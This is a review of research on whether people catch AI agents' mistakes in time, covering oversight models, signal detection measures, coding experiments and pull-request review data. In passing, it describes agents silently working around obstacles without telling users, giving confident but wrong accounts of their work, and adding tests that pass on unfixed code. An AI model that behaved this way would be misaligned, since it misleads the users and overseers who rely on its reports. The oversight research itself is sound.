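# Whether users detect and correct AI agent mistakes in time

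## What it takes to catch an agent's mistake in time

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or clicking on web pages, with little or no step-by-step instruction. Some agents write and test software. Others use a web browser to search, compare, fill in forms and pay on their user's behalf. A run is one continuous stretch of this work, from the instruction to the final result. Most products show the user a record of the run, called a trace, with the agent's plan, actions, explanations and screenshots.

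The usual safeguard against an agent's mistakes is a person who notices and steps in. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act provides for human overseers of high-risk systems. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), many fields now treat such oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but researchers do not yet understand the conditions under which it works.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two museum tickets for Saturday 14 November, and the agent selects Sunday the 15th. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to point out that users have to notice a mistake before they can correct it. When people buy their own tickets, they click on the date themselves and have the calendar in view if they slip. If they delegate the purchase, they get a finished booking after perhaps forty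 actions and have to find the one wrong choice among many they did not make.

### From doing the work to supervising it

Long before AI agents existed, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this change of job in process plants and on flight decks. She argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Ironically, the company installs the automation because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it. Some plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

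Her paper is an argument based on the human-factors research of its day and includes no new experiment. A ticket buyer is in some ways in an easier position than a plant operator, because the buyer can usually read the trace afterwards and can often stop the run without damage. But in both cases, the machine acts and the person has to stay alert while watching work that mostly goes right.

An error is much easier to catch when it has an outward sign. If the museum's site declines the card, the run stops with an error message, which makes this a visible failure. The Sunday booking is a silent defect because the payment clears, the confirmation email arrives, and the agent reports success. The ticket clearly shows the date, but nothing marks it as wrong.

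Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She had noticed that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend can no longer be controlled. An agent that finds Saturday sold out and books Sunday without telling the user does something similar, because it works around the obstacle that would have alerted them.

### Four steps, multiplied

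Gaube and colleagues list what oversight needs. The relevant information has to be available, the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly, the overseer has to be able to act, and a workable intervention has to exist. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, follow programmers through a similar sequence as they check an agent's code. For the ticket buyer it comes down to four steps:

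1. The user looks, instead of taking the agent's success message as the end of the matter.
2. The user obtains evidence that could reveal the error, which here means the date. Someone who checks the price, the number of tickets and the name of the museum has looked, but at nothing that could expose this mistake.
3. The user recognizes what the evidence shows. It is quite possible to read "15 November" and not register that the 15th is a Sunday.
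4. The user acts before the effect is final.

Write *L*, *E*, *R* and *A* for looking, evidence, recognition and action in time. The chance of catching the error is then a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{caught in time}) = P(L)\times P(E\mid L)\times P(R\mid L,E)\times P(A\mid L,E,R)$$

In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 bookings for the wrong day. Users look at 900 of them (90%), see the date in 720 of those (80%), realize it is wrong in 648 (90%), and cancel in time in 486 (75%). Each step works at least 75% of the time, but more than half of the errors are not corrected in time. Raising the weakest step from 75% to 90% would increase the share corrected in time only from 49% to 58%. To correct 90% of the errors with four equally reliable steps, each step would have to work about 97% of the time.

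The formula is exact even when the steps depend on each other, as when a hurried user looks less often and also reads less carefully, because each factor counts only the cases that passed the previous step. It would fail if the rates came from different groups of people. Users who searched for the date will probably interpret it better than users who were shown it, so a recognition rate from a study that shows people the evidence shouldn't be used in a calculation where they have to find it.

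Splitting the total into factors also shows where help would be useful. A "payment declined" message pushes the first two factors close to 1 because it prompts the user to look and supplies the evidence. When a defect is silent, the user has to think to look and then find the evidence.

### The time condition

The fourth step hides a race. The time window is the interval between the first sign of an error and the moment its effect can no longer be prevented. The window opens when the agent picks the wrong date, whether or not anybody is watching. Four delays then have to fit inside it:

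$$t_{\text{surface}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{judge}} + t_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{window}}$$

A sign of the mistake has to appear on the user's screen, and the user has to notice it, decide that it means trouble and act on it. Nuclear engineers divide an operator's response into similar stages. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* separates the delay before the operator receives a cue, the time to diagnose the problem and the time to carry out the response, and compares them with a "system time window" that runs from the reactor trip to the undesired end state. In its guidance on manual actions during fires, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for both adequate time to finish the actions and timed demonstrations in which operators carry them out as far as possible.

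Suppose first that the museum refunds any ticket until midnight. At 10:00 the agent mistakenly selects Sunday, and the confirmation arrives at 10:02. The user is in a meeting and doesn't open it until 11:30, then spends three minutes checking it against a calendar and five more canceling and rebooking. Despite the user's slow response, the mistake is corrected in 98 minutes, well within the 14-hour window.

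Now suppose that the tickets are non-refundable and that payment completes 40 seconds after the agent selects the date. The user watches the whole run. The date appears on screen after 5 seconds, and the user looks at it 20 seconds later. Recognizing the mistake takes another 10 seconds, and finding and pressing the stop button takes 10 more. The user did everything right but stopped the agent at 45 seconds, five seconds after the payment completed.

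An approval prompt before payment changes the second case, because the agent waits until the user answers. Magentic-UI, the web agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, asks for approval before irreversible actions. The pause gives the user time to correct the mistake, but the user still has to read the date to notice it.

Mistakes often don't fit neatly into "reversible" or "irreversible", because the user may have longer to correct one effect of a mistake than another. A refund brings back the money, but Saturday's tickets may have sold out while the user was in the meeting. Users who have been away also take longer to judge what the agent has done. Bainbridge described plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a user who returns to a half-finished run has had no such preparation.

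She saw no role for the operator in handling failures that unfold within seconds. A process that can fail this quickly needs a reliable automatic response, and engineers should not build it if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Because the delays vary from run to run, the last factor in the chain is the probability that their sum fits within the window. Many corrections can come too late even when the average response time is shorter than the window.

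### Why accuracy is a poor measure of detection

So far the example has contained only wrong bookings, but most bookings are right, and a user who cancels those too is not much help. Studies therefore need to measure two rates. The detection rate, *H*, is the share of errors that the reviewer identifies; psychologists call it the hit rate. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of correct work that the reviewer judges wrong.

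Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, connects the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI outputs. The idea is that every booking gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Wrong bookings give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer objects whenever the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), measures how far apart the two groups lie for that reviewer. The response criterion, *c*, measures where the reviewer has put the threshold:

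$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) includes an example in which a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085 have *z* values of 1.5 and −0.5, so *d′* is 2.0 and *c* is −0.5. A *d′* of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell mistakes from correct work. When "yes" means "this is wrong", a reviewer with a negative *c* objects readily and one with a positive *c* objects reluctantly.

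Three invented reviewers check the same 100 bookings, of which 10 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong bookings caught (of 10) | Right bookings rejected (of 90) | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 18 | 78% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Ben | 6 | 9 | 87% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Cleo | 4 | 8 | 86% | 1.09 | 0.80 |

Ben's accuracy is nine points higher than Ana's, entirely because he objects to fewer correct bookings. He misses as many errors as she does. Cleo is no better than Ana at telling wrong bookings from correct ones, but she needs more evidence before she objects. She catches two fewer errors than Ana, yet her accuracy is eight points higher. Someone who accepted all 100 bookings unread would score 90% and beat all three. When one booking in ten is wrong, the correct bookings together carry nine times the weight of the wrong ones in the accuracy score, and this imbalance grows as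 errors become rarer.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models rather than people as overseers, points out that accuracy can change because the judge sees the difference better or because the judge has become more suspicious. The two causes call for different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that radiologists used to disagree over the same X-rays, and no one knew why until researchers found that differing thresholds for suspicion were partly to blame. Radiologists were then instructed to go through all the images with a low threshold and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold, which required neither better eyesight nor better X-rays.

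In an experiment with people, AI help shifted the threshold but hardly changed accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 participants judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help prepared with GPT-4 and calibrated to be right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor *d′* differed significantly between the conditions. In the three conditions that included an AI recommendation, however, *c* was lower by 0.19 to 0.34, meaning that participants declared a theme present on less evidence. Word puzzles are very different from agent runs, so the shift would probably not be the same size there, but accuracy scores can still hide a change in threshold.

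*d′* is independent of the threshold only if both groups of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers cannot test this with yes-or-no answers alone. Calculating *d′* also requires a sample that includes some correct work. If every booking in a study is wrong, a participant who rejects everything gets a perfect score.

### What each kind of study can show

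Researchers can calculate a detection rate only if they know how many errors there were. In planted-error experiments they know this because they put the errors in. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 participants six short Python tasks each, with an agent whose code was correct in two, silently defective in two and visibly failing in two. With such a design, researchers can follow a participant through every step of the chain and compare conditions fairly.

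Planting errors makes a study less realistic. Seeing four faulty results in six is very different from using a tool that goes wrong once in fifty runs, and one participant who had failed a task began to suspect "a trap in the questions". The average also depends on which errors the researchers picked. In that study, participants resolved between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the task.

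In a live-agent experiment, participants work with a real agent that makes its own mistakes. In the first of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve employees of a large technology firm run Magentic-UI on three web tasks at once. The errors in such an experiment are the kind that users really meet, but they vary between participants, and researchers have to decide afterwards what counted as an error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues checked the results by hand and adjusted the standard when participants changed their minds about what they wanted. A live study with twelve people and varying errors is more useful for learning how checking goes wrong than for measuring how often it does.

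Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage logs from millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with its public API. The logs record how long agents run, which actions users approve and when users interrupt. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step, yet interrupt it more often during complex tasks. The more frequent interruptions could reflect better supervision, harder tasks or more false alarms. Interruption logs cannot be used to calculate a detection rate because they omit the errors that nobody noticed.

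Incident reports start from harm that has already happened. A good one can reconstruct the whole sequence, including how long the user had to catch the mistake and what was on their screen, and a single case is enough to prove that a certain failure is possible. Reports don't show how often that failure happens, because a booking for the wrong day never becomes an incident if the user cancels it in time or if nobody traces it back to the agent. Bainbridge had the same difficulty with records of design errors in automated plants, because people report some types of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error came from.

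## Finding planted defects in code an agent has just written

Code is convenient for planting errors because a researcher can change one comparison sign, leave the rest of the program intact, and later run a test to see whether the participant fixed the error. Dissanayake and colleagues used this method to follow each planted error from when the agent delivered it until the participant submitted the program.

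The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and all knew some Python. Six rated themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. They worked in a desktop program with a task brief, a code editor, a panel for talking to the agent, and an area for running the code on their own inputs. The brief set out every requirement, and participants could reopen it at any time. When they asked for the feature, the agent wrote it straight into the file. The researchers don't name a model behind the agent, but they had fixed in advance whether its first version would be correct.

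Before handing in a program, participants had to get it past automated "pre-merge checks", named after the tests that code must pass before it joins a shared project. They could run the checks but not read them. The introduction warned them that the checks tested only the basics, and that a program could pass them and still break a requirement or fail on an edge case.

Each participant completed three tasks, saw how the three programs had performed, and then completed three more. Each round contained one correct program, one silent defect and one visible failure. The visible failures were crude (one function returned nothing), and a comment next to the failed checks explained the problem. Since nobody could hand in a program until the checks passed, the experiment doesn't show how often people would hand in a visibly failing program if they could.

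One of the 72 silent-defect cases has no recorded outcome. Participants resolved 28 of the other 71, or 39%.

### Why an ordinary test misses the defect

In the billing task, the program had to calculate what each member owed. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't count. The agent's version ignored refunds as well as cancelled charges.

In an invented example, a member with one approved charge of $50 owes $50, and the faulty code returns $50. If the member also has a cancelled charge of $20, the correct answer is still $50, and the faulty code returns that too. This second test looks careful because it tries one of the special cases in the brief, but it can't expose the defect. A test with a refund can, because after a $50 charge and a $50 refund the member should owe nothing, but the faulty code still returns $50.

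The other five defects were just as selective. Each one showed up only for inputs with a particular feature:

| Task | Planted defect | Input that exposes it | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Tags | Merges "HIIT" and "hiit", then separates them again when sorting | Tags that differ only in capital letters | 6 of 12 |
| Waitlist | Keeps the request listed first, not the earliest one | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
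| Equipment | Keeps the status listed first, not the latest one | Readings that are out of time order | 4 of 12 |
| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Conflicts | Merges classes that run back to back | A class that ends exactly when the next begins | 1 of 12 |

The researchers had not seen this spread, from 8% to 75%, in their pilot. The average of 39% holds only for these six defects.

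Billing errors may have been so much easier to find because people know what a bill should come to. If a member has been fully refunded and still owes $50, the balance is obviously wrong, but a room that is occupied from 9 to 11 looks reasonable even if the program wrongly merged two classes to produce that time slot. The experiment did not test this explanation.

### Where the checking broke down

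Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases.

In 23 cases, however, the extra work was generic. Participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its code without telling it what to look for. In 40 cases they examined a risk that came from the task's own requirements. In five of these, the risk was unrelated to the defect, like the cancelled charge in the billing example. The other 35 produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of them participants did not see what the evidence meant. Participants recognized the defect in the remaining 30 cases and repaired it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

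In terms of the four steps (looking, obtaining evidence, recognizing the error and acting on it), the main route comes to

$$\frac{65}{71}\times\frac{35}{65}\times\frac{30}{35}\times\frac{26}{30}=\frac{26}{71}\approx 37\%$$

or 92% × 54% × 86% × 87%. The evidence step is by far the weakest. If everyone who had the evidence had also recognized the defect, the result would have risen only to 43%. If 90% of those who checked had obtained revealing evidence, it would have risen to 61%, provided that they read this evidence as well as the people who found it by themselves. Acting in time here means repairing the code before handing it in.

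Interviews after the experiment were consistent with this. One participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases. Another had the agent write tests and then ran them. Both tried to verify the code, but they may not have worked out what might be wrong with it. A third noticed that the supplied example didn't include capital letters, tested that requirement separately, and found that the code failed.

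People may not recognize a defect even when someone else shows them the evidence. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. The programmers saw everything they needed on one screen: a short function, a description of what it does, and the assertion. The 26 functions came from HumanEval, a set of programming problems from OpenAI, and older language models (GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4) had written the assertions.

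Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but identified only 49% of the incorrect ones. Random guessing would have caught about as many errors, but it would also have rejected half of the correct assertions. With a hit rate of 0.49 and a false-alarm rate of 0.26, *d′* is about 0.6 and *c* about 0.3, so participants were weak at distinguishing correct from incorrect assertions and somewhat reluctant to object. These values are rough because they pool all participants and functions. Dissanayake and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for their correct programs, so the same calculation isn't possible for their study.

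One of the functions returns the elements that two lists have in common, each once. The incorrect assertion compares this result with a list that can still contain duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion called it wrong, and about 8% of those who saw the correct assertion called that wrong too. For another function, which checks parentheses, 82% called the incorrect assertion wrong and 82% called the correct one wrong. The detection rates of 10% and 82% therefore mostly reflect how readily participants called any assertion wrong.

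Kaufman and Murali then asked ten more programmers to think aloud. The programmers did better when they could compare each part of the assertion with a phrase in the description and see, for example, that the requirement for whole numbers was missing. They relied on intuition in 12 of 50 judgments and were wrong in seven of those. The researchers had designed their main experiment to test explanatory comments and had not expected the gap between correct and incorrect assertions, so their analysis of it is exploratory.

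### Confidence, time and skill

After each task, Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that the program met all requirements. Participants answered 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed a silent defect. Their average rating was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. Confidence was therefore slightly higher when the defect had been resolved, but the difference is too small to identify which programs need a second look. In the experiment with assertions, average confidence also stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not the participant had judged it correctly.

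Participants knew more about how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 on average when they had resolved the silent defect and 3.49 when they had not. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points higher on the one they had resolved. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's usual rating. People who generally called themselves thorough did not spend more time or run more tests than other participants.

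In both experiments the researchers chose which errors people saw, but overconfidence also appears when nobody selects the errors. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, had 72 people with training in software requirements write a Python program with ChatGPT-4o, a chat assistant rather than an agent that edits files itself. Participants wrote at least five tests, confirmed that their program passed them, and predicted how it would score on the researchers' 33 hidden tests. The 24 people without a written specification overestimated their results by about 23 percentage points. On average, their programs failed almost 22 of the 33 tests. Some of the overestimate may have arisen because the tests covered "plausible domain rules" as well as the functions in the brief, and participants could not be sure which rules the researchers had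 in mind.

Professional developers also miss security flaws. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 of them completed tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. They knew that the researchers would evaluate security, but none produced a fully secure program in either condition, and many did not realize that theirs was insecure. Since they failed without Copilot too, the problem isn't specific to AI-written code. In 14 coding sessions with AI assistants in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One immediately saw that the code took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could pose as anyone else. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns, and it named a weakness the participant hadn't considered. Asking the AI can therefore reveal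 problems the user missed, particularly if the question names the kind of problem to look for.

Explanations can raise confidence without improving judgment. Kaufman and Murali found that, contrary to their prediction, plain-English comments gave no overall benefit to people judging the assertions, even when the comments described the assertion exactly. When comments left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were right 54% of the time, against 63% with no comment, and were more confident (4.25 against 3.99). The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only in comparison with the exact comments. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), programmers first tried a problem alone and then received an AI solution with or without comments. The comments influenced how much of the solution they adopted, regardless of their expertise. An agent that explains its code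 well may therefore get more of it accepted, whether or not the code is right.

Time spent on a task seems to indicate success better than confidence does. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. But part of the extra time is a result of finding the defect, because participants then had to repair it and test the repair. Time also predicts little across tasks. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on the conflicts task, where one in twelve succeeded, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where nine in twelve did.

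The assertion experiment gives a cleaner comparison because participants had nothing to repair. They took 123 seconds when they correctly identified an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. When the assertion was correct, right and wrong answers took nearly the same time. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied students who used a code-completion tool with built-in attention checks. Students who accepted more suggestions with the tab key did worse on the checks, and those who spent longer looking at suggestions did better. These findings are all correlations. People who already suspect an error will look for longer, so forcing everyone to wait might achieve much less.

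Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements, heart rate, typing and cursor movements. Neither gaze nor heart rate reliably indicated that someone was about to miss a defect. But participants spent 62% of the time not typing on tasks where they resolved the silent defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking in these pauses. If so, counting keystrokes or prompts would be a poor way to tell who is checking the agent's work.

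Programming skill helped in this experiment. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though these rates are imprecise because only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that general programming experience or experience with Python, assertions or language models predicted accuracy. Both results could hold because the tasks differed. Participants in the agent experiment had to devise a test that revealed the defect and then repair the code, and programming skill helps with both, while Kaufman and Murali's participants judged finished assertions.

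### What made people check better

Between the first and second rounds, the share of silent defects that participants resolved rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) to 51.4% (18 of 35). Their checks improved, with the share of cases with revealing evidence rising from 42% to 57% and the share in which participants recognized the defect rising from 31% to 54%. They did not check more often; about 92% of cases included some extra checking in the first round and 91% in the second.

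During the break, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the real results of their first three programs, and several participants reported that they checked more carefully afterwards. Everyone had seen these results and practised on three tasks by then, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the results from the effect of practice. Most people who use an agent at work get no such report, so they may never find out that they missed a silent defect.

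A visible failure is a more natural warning. In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which had jolted them into checking things again. There is good evidence that people can deal with a failure once they see it. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, secretly put small bugs into working code that GPT-4o-mini had generated for 917 programming students, then showed them which tests failed. The students often edited the code directly, and they succeeded on their next attempt more often than when the code had failed because of their own unclear prompt. But they already knew from the failing tests that something was wrong.

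The alertness that follows a visible failure may fade after a single correct program. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure. When one correct program came in between, they resolved one of 11 (9%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive because the 11 cases come from only six people.

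The drop to 9% is another reason for caution. If a warning simply wore off, participants should have returned to about 39%, the share of silent defects they resolved when the defect came before the visible failure in its round. Perhaps one success reassures people more than the failure had alarmed them, or perhaps these six people did badly by chance. The 39% isn't a clean baseline either, since half of those cases come from the second round, when everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

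The paper's figures also disagree slightly. It gives an overall rate of 40% for silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the two groups add up to 13 of 35, or 37%. The discrepancy matters because if the missing success belonged to the smaller group, the comparison would be 12 of 24 against 2 of 11. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a *p* of about 0.14, well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

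Evidence is mixed on whether labelling code as AI-written works as a lasting warning. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. In the largest, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed change and varied whether the label named a human or an AI. They found no statistically supported effect of the label. In a study of only 28 people, Tang and colleagues found that participants who knew a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of validation and performed better.

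In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code that was sometimes labelled as AI-generated. On the more complex code, participants looked at labelled passages for up to 60% longer. Their eye movements did not become more detailed, which the researchers take to mean that they were no more thorough. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to count how many the participants found, so the study does not show whether the extra time helped them find more.

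Writing down the requirements first has a stronger effect, though partly on the code itself. Onagh and Nayebi had one group list the rules that must always hold, the behavior that the program must not show, and the edge cases before using ChatGPT. Their programs failed about 11 of the 33 hidden tests, half as many as those of the group without a specification. The participants also went from overconfidence to underestimating their results by 22 percentage points. The researchers describe this as improved calibration, but the error is as large as before, in the opposite direction. Pessimism could still be useful if it leads people to test once more, but it doesn't show that they can tell a correct program from a faulty one. A written list of edge cases might well help with the evidence step, since it gives the user cases to test, but this experiment did not measure that directly.

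### From one function to a large repository

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, each defect sat in a single function, and the participant knew which one. A change to a large software project can touch many files, and the mistake may lie in how they work together. Singh and colleagues varied complexity as well as labels, and developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. This suggests that people would do worse on real projects than on short tasks, but it doesn't establish that, because each developer still judged a single proposed change.

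The brief also made the planted defects easier to find, because each one broke a requirement that participants could look up. Agents working on real projects also leave defects that no brief mentions. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tested 11 models on changes from 35 open-source projects. On average, the agents resolved 60.7% of the tasks as described, but they scored only 14.8% on anticipating defects that the description left out and that maintainers later had to fix. Reviewers would not find these defects by comparing the code with its description.

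The planted defects may also be unrepresentative. A wrong comparison sign or an ignored refund is a local error that somebody can see by reading the right line. In *PROBE* (2026), coding agents searched whole repositories for bugs. Most of the bugs they reported were real, but wrong arithmetic and wrong comparisons made up a larger share of their reports than of the bugs that maintainers fix. If the bugs that matter to maintainers are less local, a person's success with six small functions is weak evidence of how many of those bugs they would catch.

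Real reviewers could do better for other reasons. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. A programmer whose company will run the code has more reason to check it, and usually knows the project. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 61% said they require more evidence before approving a change written by an AI than one written by a person. But participants in the experiment also believed they had checked well enough, so practitioners' reports of their own standards are weak evidence of what they catch.

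Participants also knew they were being observed, and they had only six tasks. At work, faults are rarer and people check code all day, so they have more time to grow tired and fewer reminders to stay suspicious. Projects also have tests, colleagues and, increasingly, automated reviewers that may catch what one person misses.

No single correction can turn 39% into a figure for real projects, because some of these differences would raise it, others would lower it, and nobody has measured most of them. The pattern behind the figure is better supported, because confident people, including professional developers who knew that security mattered, also missed errors that nobody had planted.

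Researchers also can't get the share of bugs that humans catch directly from a project's history. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark for automated reviewers, puts the share that humans catch alone at 50%, but this figure results from how the benchmark combines bugs that people found before a change was merged with bugs that surfaced afterwards. Neither group includes bugs that nobody has found yet.

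## Reviewing agents' code changes in working software projects

In a working project, an agent's code usually arrives as a pull request, a proposal to change the shared code. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add refunds to a billing program. The agent edits a copy of the project and opens a pull request on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Automated tests run on the new version. Reviewers see which lines the agent added or deleted, and they can comment, ask for revisions or approve. Someone in charge of the project then merges the change into the shared code or closes the request.

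If the agent got the refunds wrong, the developer could notice before submitting, a test could fail, or a reviewer could spot the error. After the merge, a customer may complain about a bill. The project can then revert the change, which restores the old code, or merge another pull request that fixes the mistake.

GitHub keeps a public record of most of these steps. Several of the studies below use AIDev, a collection of pull requests by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, so their results overlap. These studies mostly describe agents from late 2024 to mid-2025, which newer versions have since replaced.

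### From submission to merge

Projects merge agents' pull requests less often than people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports merge rates of 76.8% for 31,268 closed agent requests and 82.8% for 6,135 human ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found a much wider gap in five repositories from January to June 2025, with merge rates of 41% for 1,059 agent requests and 80% for 953 human ones. Once a reviewer had approved them, agent and human requests were merged at nearly the same rate (95% and 96%). Without an approval, the projects still merged 61% of human requests but only 12% of agent requests. Part of the gap may therefore reflect who can skip formal approval.

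Comparisons of agents' merge rates depend heavily on which repositories each agent works in. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 agent requests in 489 Python repositories up to November 2025. Projects merged 90% of Codex's requests and 76% of Claude Code's. After the researchers adjusted for the repository, the rates were 73.5% for Codex and 84.3% for Claude Code, and the difference was not statistically significant. Human requests had a merge rate of about 85%.

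A closed pull request doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer caught an error. Peralta and colleagues manually analyzed 717 agent pull requests and attributed only 35.7% of rejections to the agent's failure to do the task, according to Mazloomzadeh and colleagues. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Ehsani and colleagues found most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests.

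Projects can merge an agent's code without anyone checking it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. Human review may be becoming more common. In the GitHub data analyzed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), the share of agents' merged pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 toward about 14%, the level for people's pull requests, by early 2026. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the request was the developer who had started the agent. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

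When reviewers do discuss agents' code, the conversations are slightly longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 conversations about particular blocks of code in 300 GitHub projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Conversations averaged about 1.97 comments (which the paper calls "rounds") when people reviewed AI-generated code, 11.8% more than the 1.76 when they reviewed human-written code. Only 6,519 of the conversations began with a person reviewing an agent's code.

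The extra comments are weak evidence that reviewers checked more closely, because the agent wrote many of them. In one 16-comment exchange, the agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where that pull request was, the agent replied that it couldn't create pull requests.

Zhong and colleagues also report that 47.6% of conversations about human code led to a code change straight after the reviewer's opening comments, compared with 17.5% for agent code. The gap is largely because two thirds of the conversations about agent code continued past that point. Among conversations that ended there, about half led to a change, whether a human or an agent had written the code.

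### What developers check and what they skip

GitHub records who commented, but not what they read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All 17 regularly used coding agents, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

How closely these developers checked the code depended on what it was for. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know how the part worked. Others let the agent work freely on prototypes and mainly checked whether the result ran. The developers usually gave the agent small tasks and reviewed the output afterwards, and few watched it while it worked.

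The developers found reviewing the agent's code tiring because they hadn't written it. One developer who wanted to change a font size had to spend quite some time finding out how the program worked. Asking the agent to fix a problem also gave them more to read, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code too. To keep up, they used four shortcuts.

Some reviewers checked the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it. Others relied on passing tests. But *Merged, Not Measured* found that in most merged performance fixes by agents, the added tests also passed on the unfixed code, so passing them was not evidence that the fix worked.

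Developers also skimmed summaries, function names or diagrams for anything odd, and one compared the agent's explanation with its changes. Another participant estimated that the agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong about 10% of the time but sounded just as confident when they were.

Finally, the developers trusted the agent where they knew least. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit", but a newcomer to a language can easily miss errors in it.

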